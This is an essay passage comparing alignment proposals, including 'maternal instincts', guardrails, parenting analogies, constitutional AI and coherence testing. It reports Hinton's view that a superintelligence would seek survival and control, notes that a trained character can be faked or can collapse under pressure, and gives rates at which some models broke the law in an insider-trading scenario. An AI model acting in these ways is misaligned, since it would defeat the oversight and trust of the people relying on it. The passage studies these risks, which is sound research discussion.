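Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposes a simpler model, in which companies give AI systems "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). According to Fortune, he expects a superintelligent system to want to survive and gain control, so he does not think people can rely on keeping it under their control. He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that a baby controlling its mother is the only case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He said babies can do this because evolution made mothers unable to bear their babies' crying and gave them hormones that reward nurturing.

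Hinton's proposal describes the result he wants more clearly than a way to get it. An AI system has no hormones, so someone would have to give it a reward that has the same effect, which is the problem Byrnes is working on. In *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Harrison Dupré questions whether maternal instinct exists. Hinton has mentioned social pressure on mothers as well as instinct, and if that pressure accounts for much of the care they give, copying the instinct would not be enough.

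Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own. The Decoder reports that he wants to build AI systems that can act only to achieve the objectives they are given, within guardrails that would be the equivalent of an animal's instincts. His examples include empathy, subservience to humans and "Don't run people over". A rule about running people over is fairly easy to state and test, but empathy is harder to specify, so LeCun's version leaves the hardest part of Hinton's proposal unsolved.

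Maternal care also has drawbacks as a model for AI. A baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, but she decides what it eats, where it goes and when it sleeps. An AI with the same attitude might overrule adults for their own good. Mothers favour their own children over other people's, and some neglect or harm their own.

In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, written in the GPT-3 era, the psychologist Alison Gopnik compares people to parents and AI systems to their children. Parents have always had to raise intelligent, independent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. They do it by passing on what earlier generations learnt while giving children a safe place to experiment. Fathers, grandparents, teachers and unrelated adults do this as well as mothers, so the ability cannot depend entirely on maternal hormones.

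Gopnik (2023) points out that most theories of cooperation treat it as a bargain between independent parties, which doesn't fit a father caring for a helpless infant. The father extends his own interests to include the baby's rather than trading one against the other. Gopnik adds that care doesn't fit the main ethical theories well either. A parent may give up more for a dying child than the child gains, which a utilitarian would not recommend, and the parent's duty is to a particular child rather than to everyone.

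She points out that values may need to change when the world does, which the other proposals neglect. An AI system fixed on its makers' present goals would keep the mistakes in those goals. But parents can safely let children reject their values partly because one child has little power and many other people can restrain it, conditions that might not hold for a superintelligent system.

Children are born with drives of their own, perhaps including an inclination to help, and upbringing builds on these. If Byrnes is right that innate rewards make people receptive to praise and example, an AI raised without such rewards might learn only what its carers like to hear. Researchers could test Gopnik's proposal on a small scale by giving the same "upbringing" to agents with and without a social reward, then comparing how they behave when the carer is absent.

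### Training a described character

Companies that make language models already take another approach. They describe the character they want and train the model to behave like it. Libert and colleagues note that "helpful, honest and harmless" has become a standard description. In *constitutional AI*, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. Developers then train it on the rewritten answers, and on a model's judgements of which answers follow the principles better.

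One approach copies how people describe good motives, without copying the mechanism behind them. It has practical advantages over building a drive into the model. Developers can use it on existing models and test the results immediately. They can also combine traits that evolution has no reason to combine, such as concern for others and indifference to one's own survival. The model has no body to protect, so training does not have to give it a reason to resist shutdown.

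The weakness of this training is that it rewards answers that fit the description, which a model could produce without acquiring a lasting motive. Byrnes's point about seeming honest also applies here. A character can also give way under pressure, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did when researchers strengthened its "desperate" pattern. A coupled drive would at least keep operating when nothing in the text mentioned it, but its safety would depend on whether the designers had coupled it to the right thing.

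### Does moral competence have to come first?

In September 2026, Libert and colleagues argued that every kind of alignment requires at least coherence, because developers cannot instil any particular values in a system until its decisions are coherent. Whatever values developers choose, the system has to respond to the facts that matter and ignore the ones that don't. Otherwise, its good behaviour in one test is little evidence of how it will behave in the next.

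Libert and colleagues tested nine models in three scenarios. They varied the stakes and the wording, tested whether models took an option that everyone favoured, and measured whether a model made the same decision nearly every time it faced the same situation. None of the models passed all four tests in all three scenarios, and in the data-policy scenario six of the nine chose almost at random. Libert and colleagues leave open why. The models may have an underlying policy that superficial details obscure, in which case further training could bring it out. Or they may have no such policy, and the wording may be part of what determines each decision. In that case, developers would have to rely on restricting what the system can do.

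Libert and colleagues' own results give some reason to doubt that coherence must come first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 habitually answered the data-policy question directly, sometimes even when everyone involved preferred the link, which looks like a firm value without full competence. Libert and colleagues would rightly say that a firm leaning is not yet a coherent policy, but it may be most of what a developer needs if the only goal is that a system never do one particular thing.

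They also tested seven models on a well-known scenario about illegal insider trading, varying the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B practically never broke the law in 300 runs at each of 11 temperatures, while DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5% of runs at the lowest temperature and 53% at a mid-range one. This shows that a specific prohibition can be very stable in some models. It would be stronger evidence against the argument if the refusals also survived rewording, but paraphrasing the scenario could change how often a model broke the law by as much as 88.7 percentage points.

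Another objection comes from human development. Parents teach a child not to hit people long before her moral judgements are consistent, and she may become consistent by learning such rules. To check whether this holds for models, researchers could train one copy of a model to give the same decision across paraphrases, without favouring either option, and another copy to have a described character, then test both on unfamiliar scenarios. If the copy with the character became just as coherent, values and competence could develop together, and the proposed order would be wrong. If only the copy trained for consistency improved, the argument for that order would be much stronger.

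People should take the same tests, to check whether the standard is too strict even for them. Libert and colleagues advise against using their score as a training reward for now, because a model might raise it by following rigid rules and giving less weight to the details of each case.
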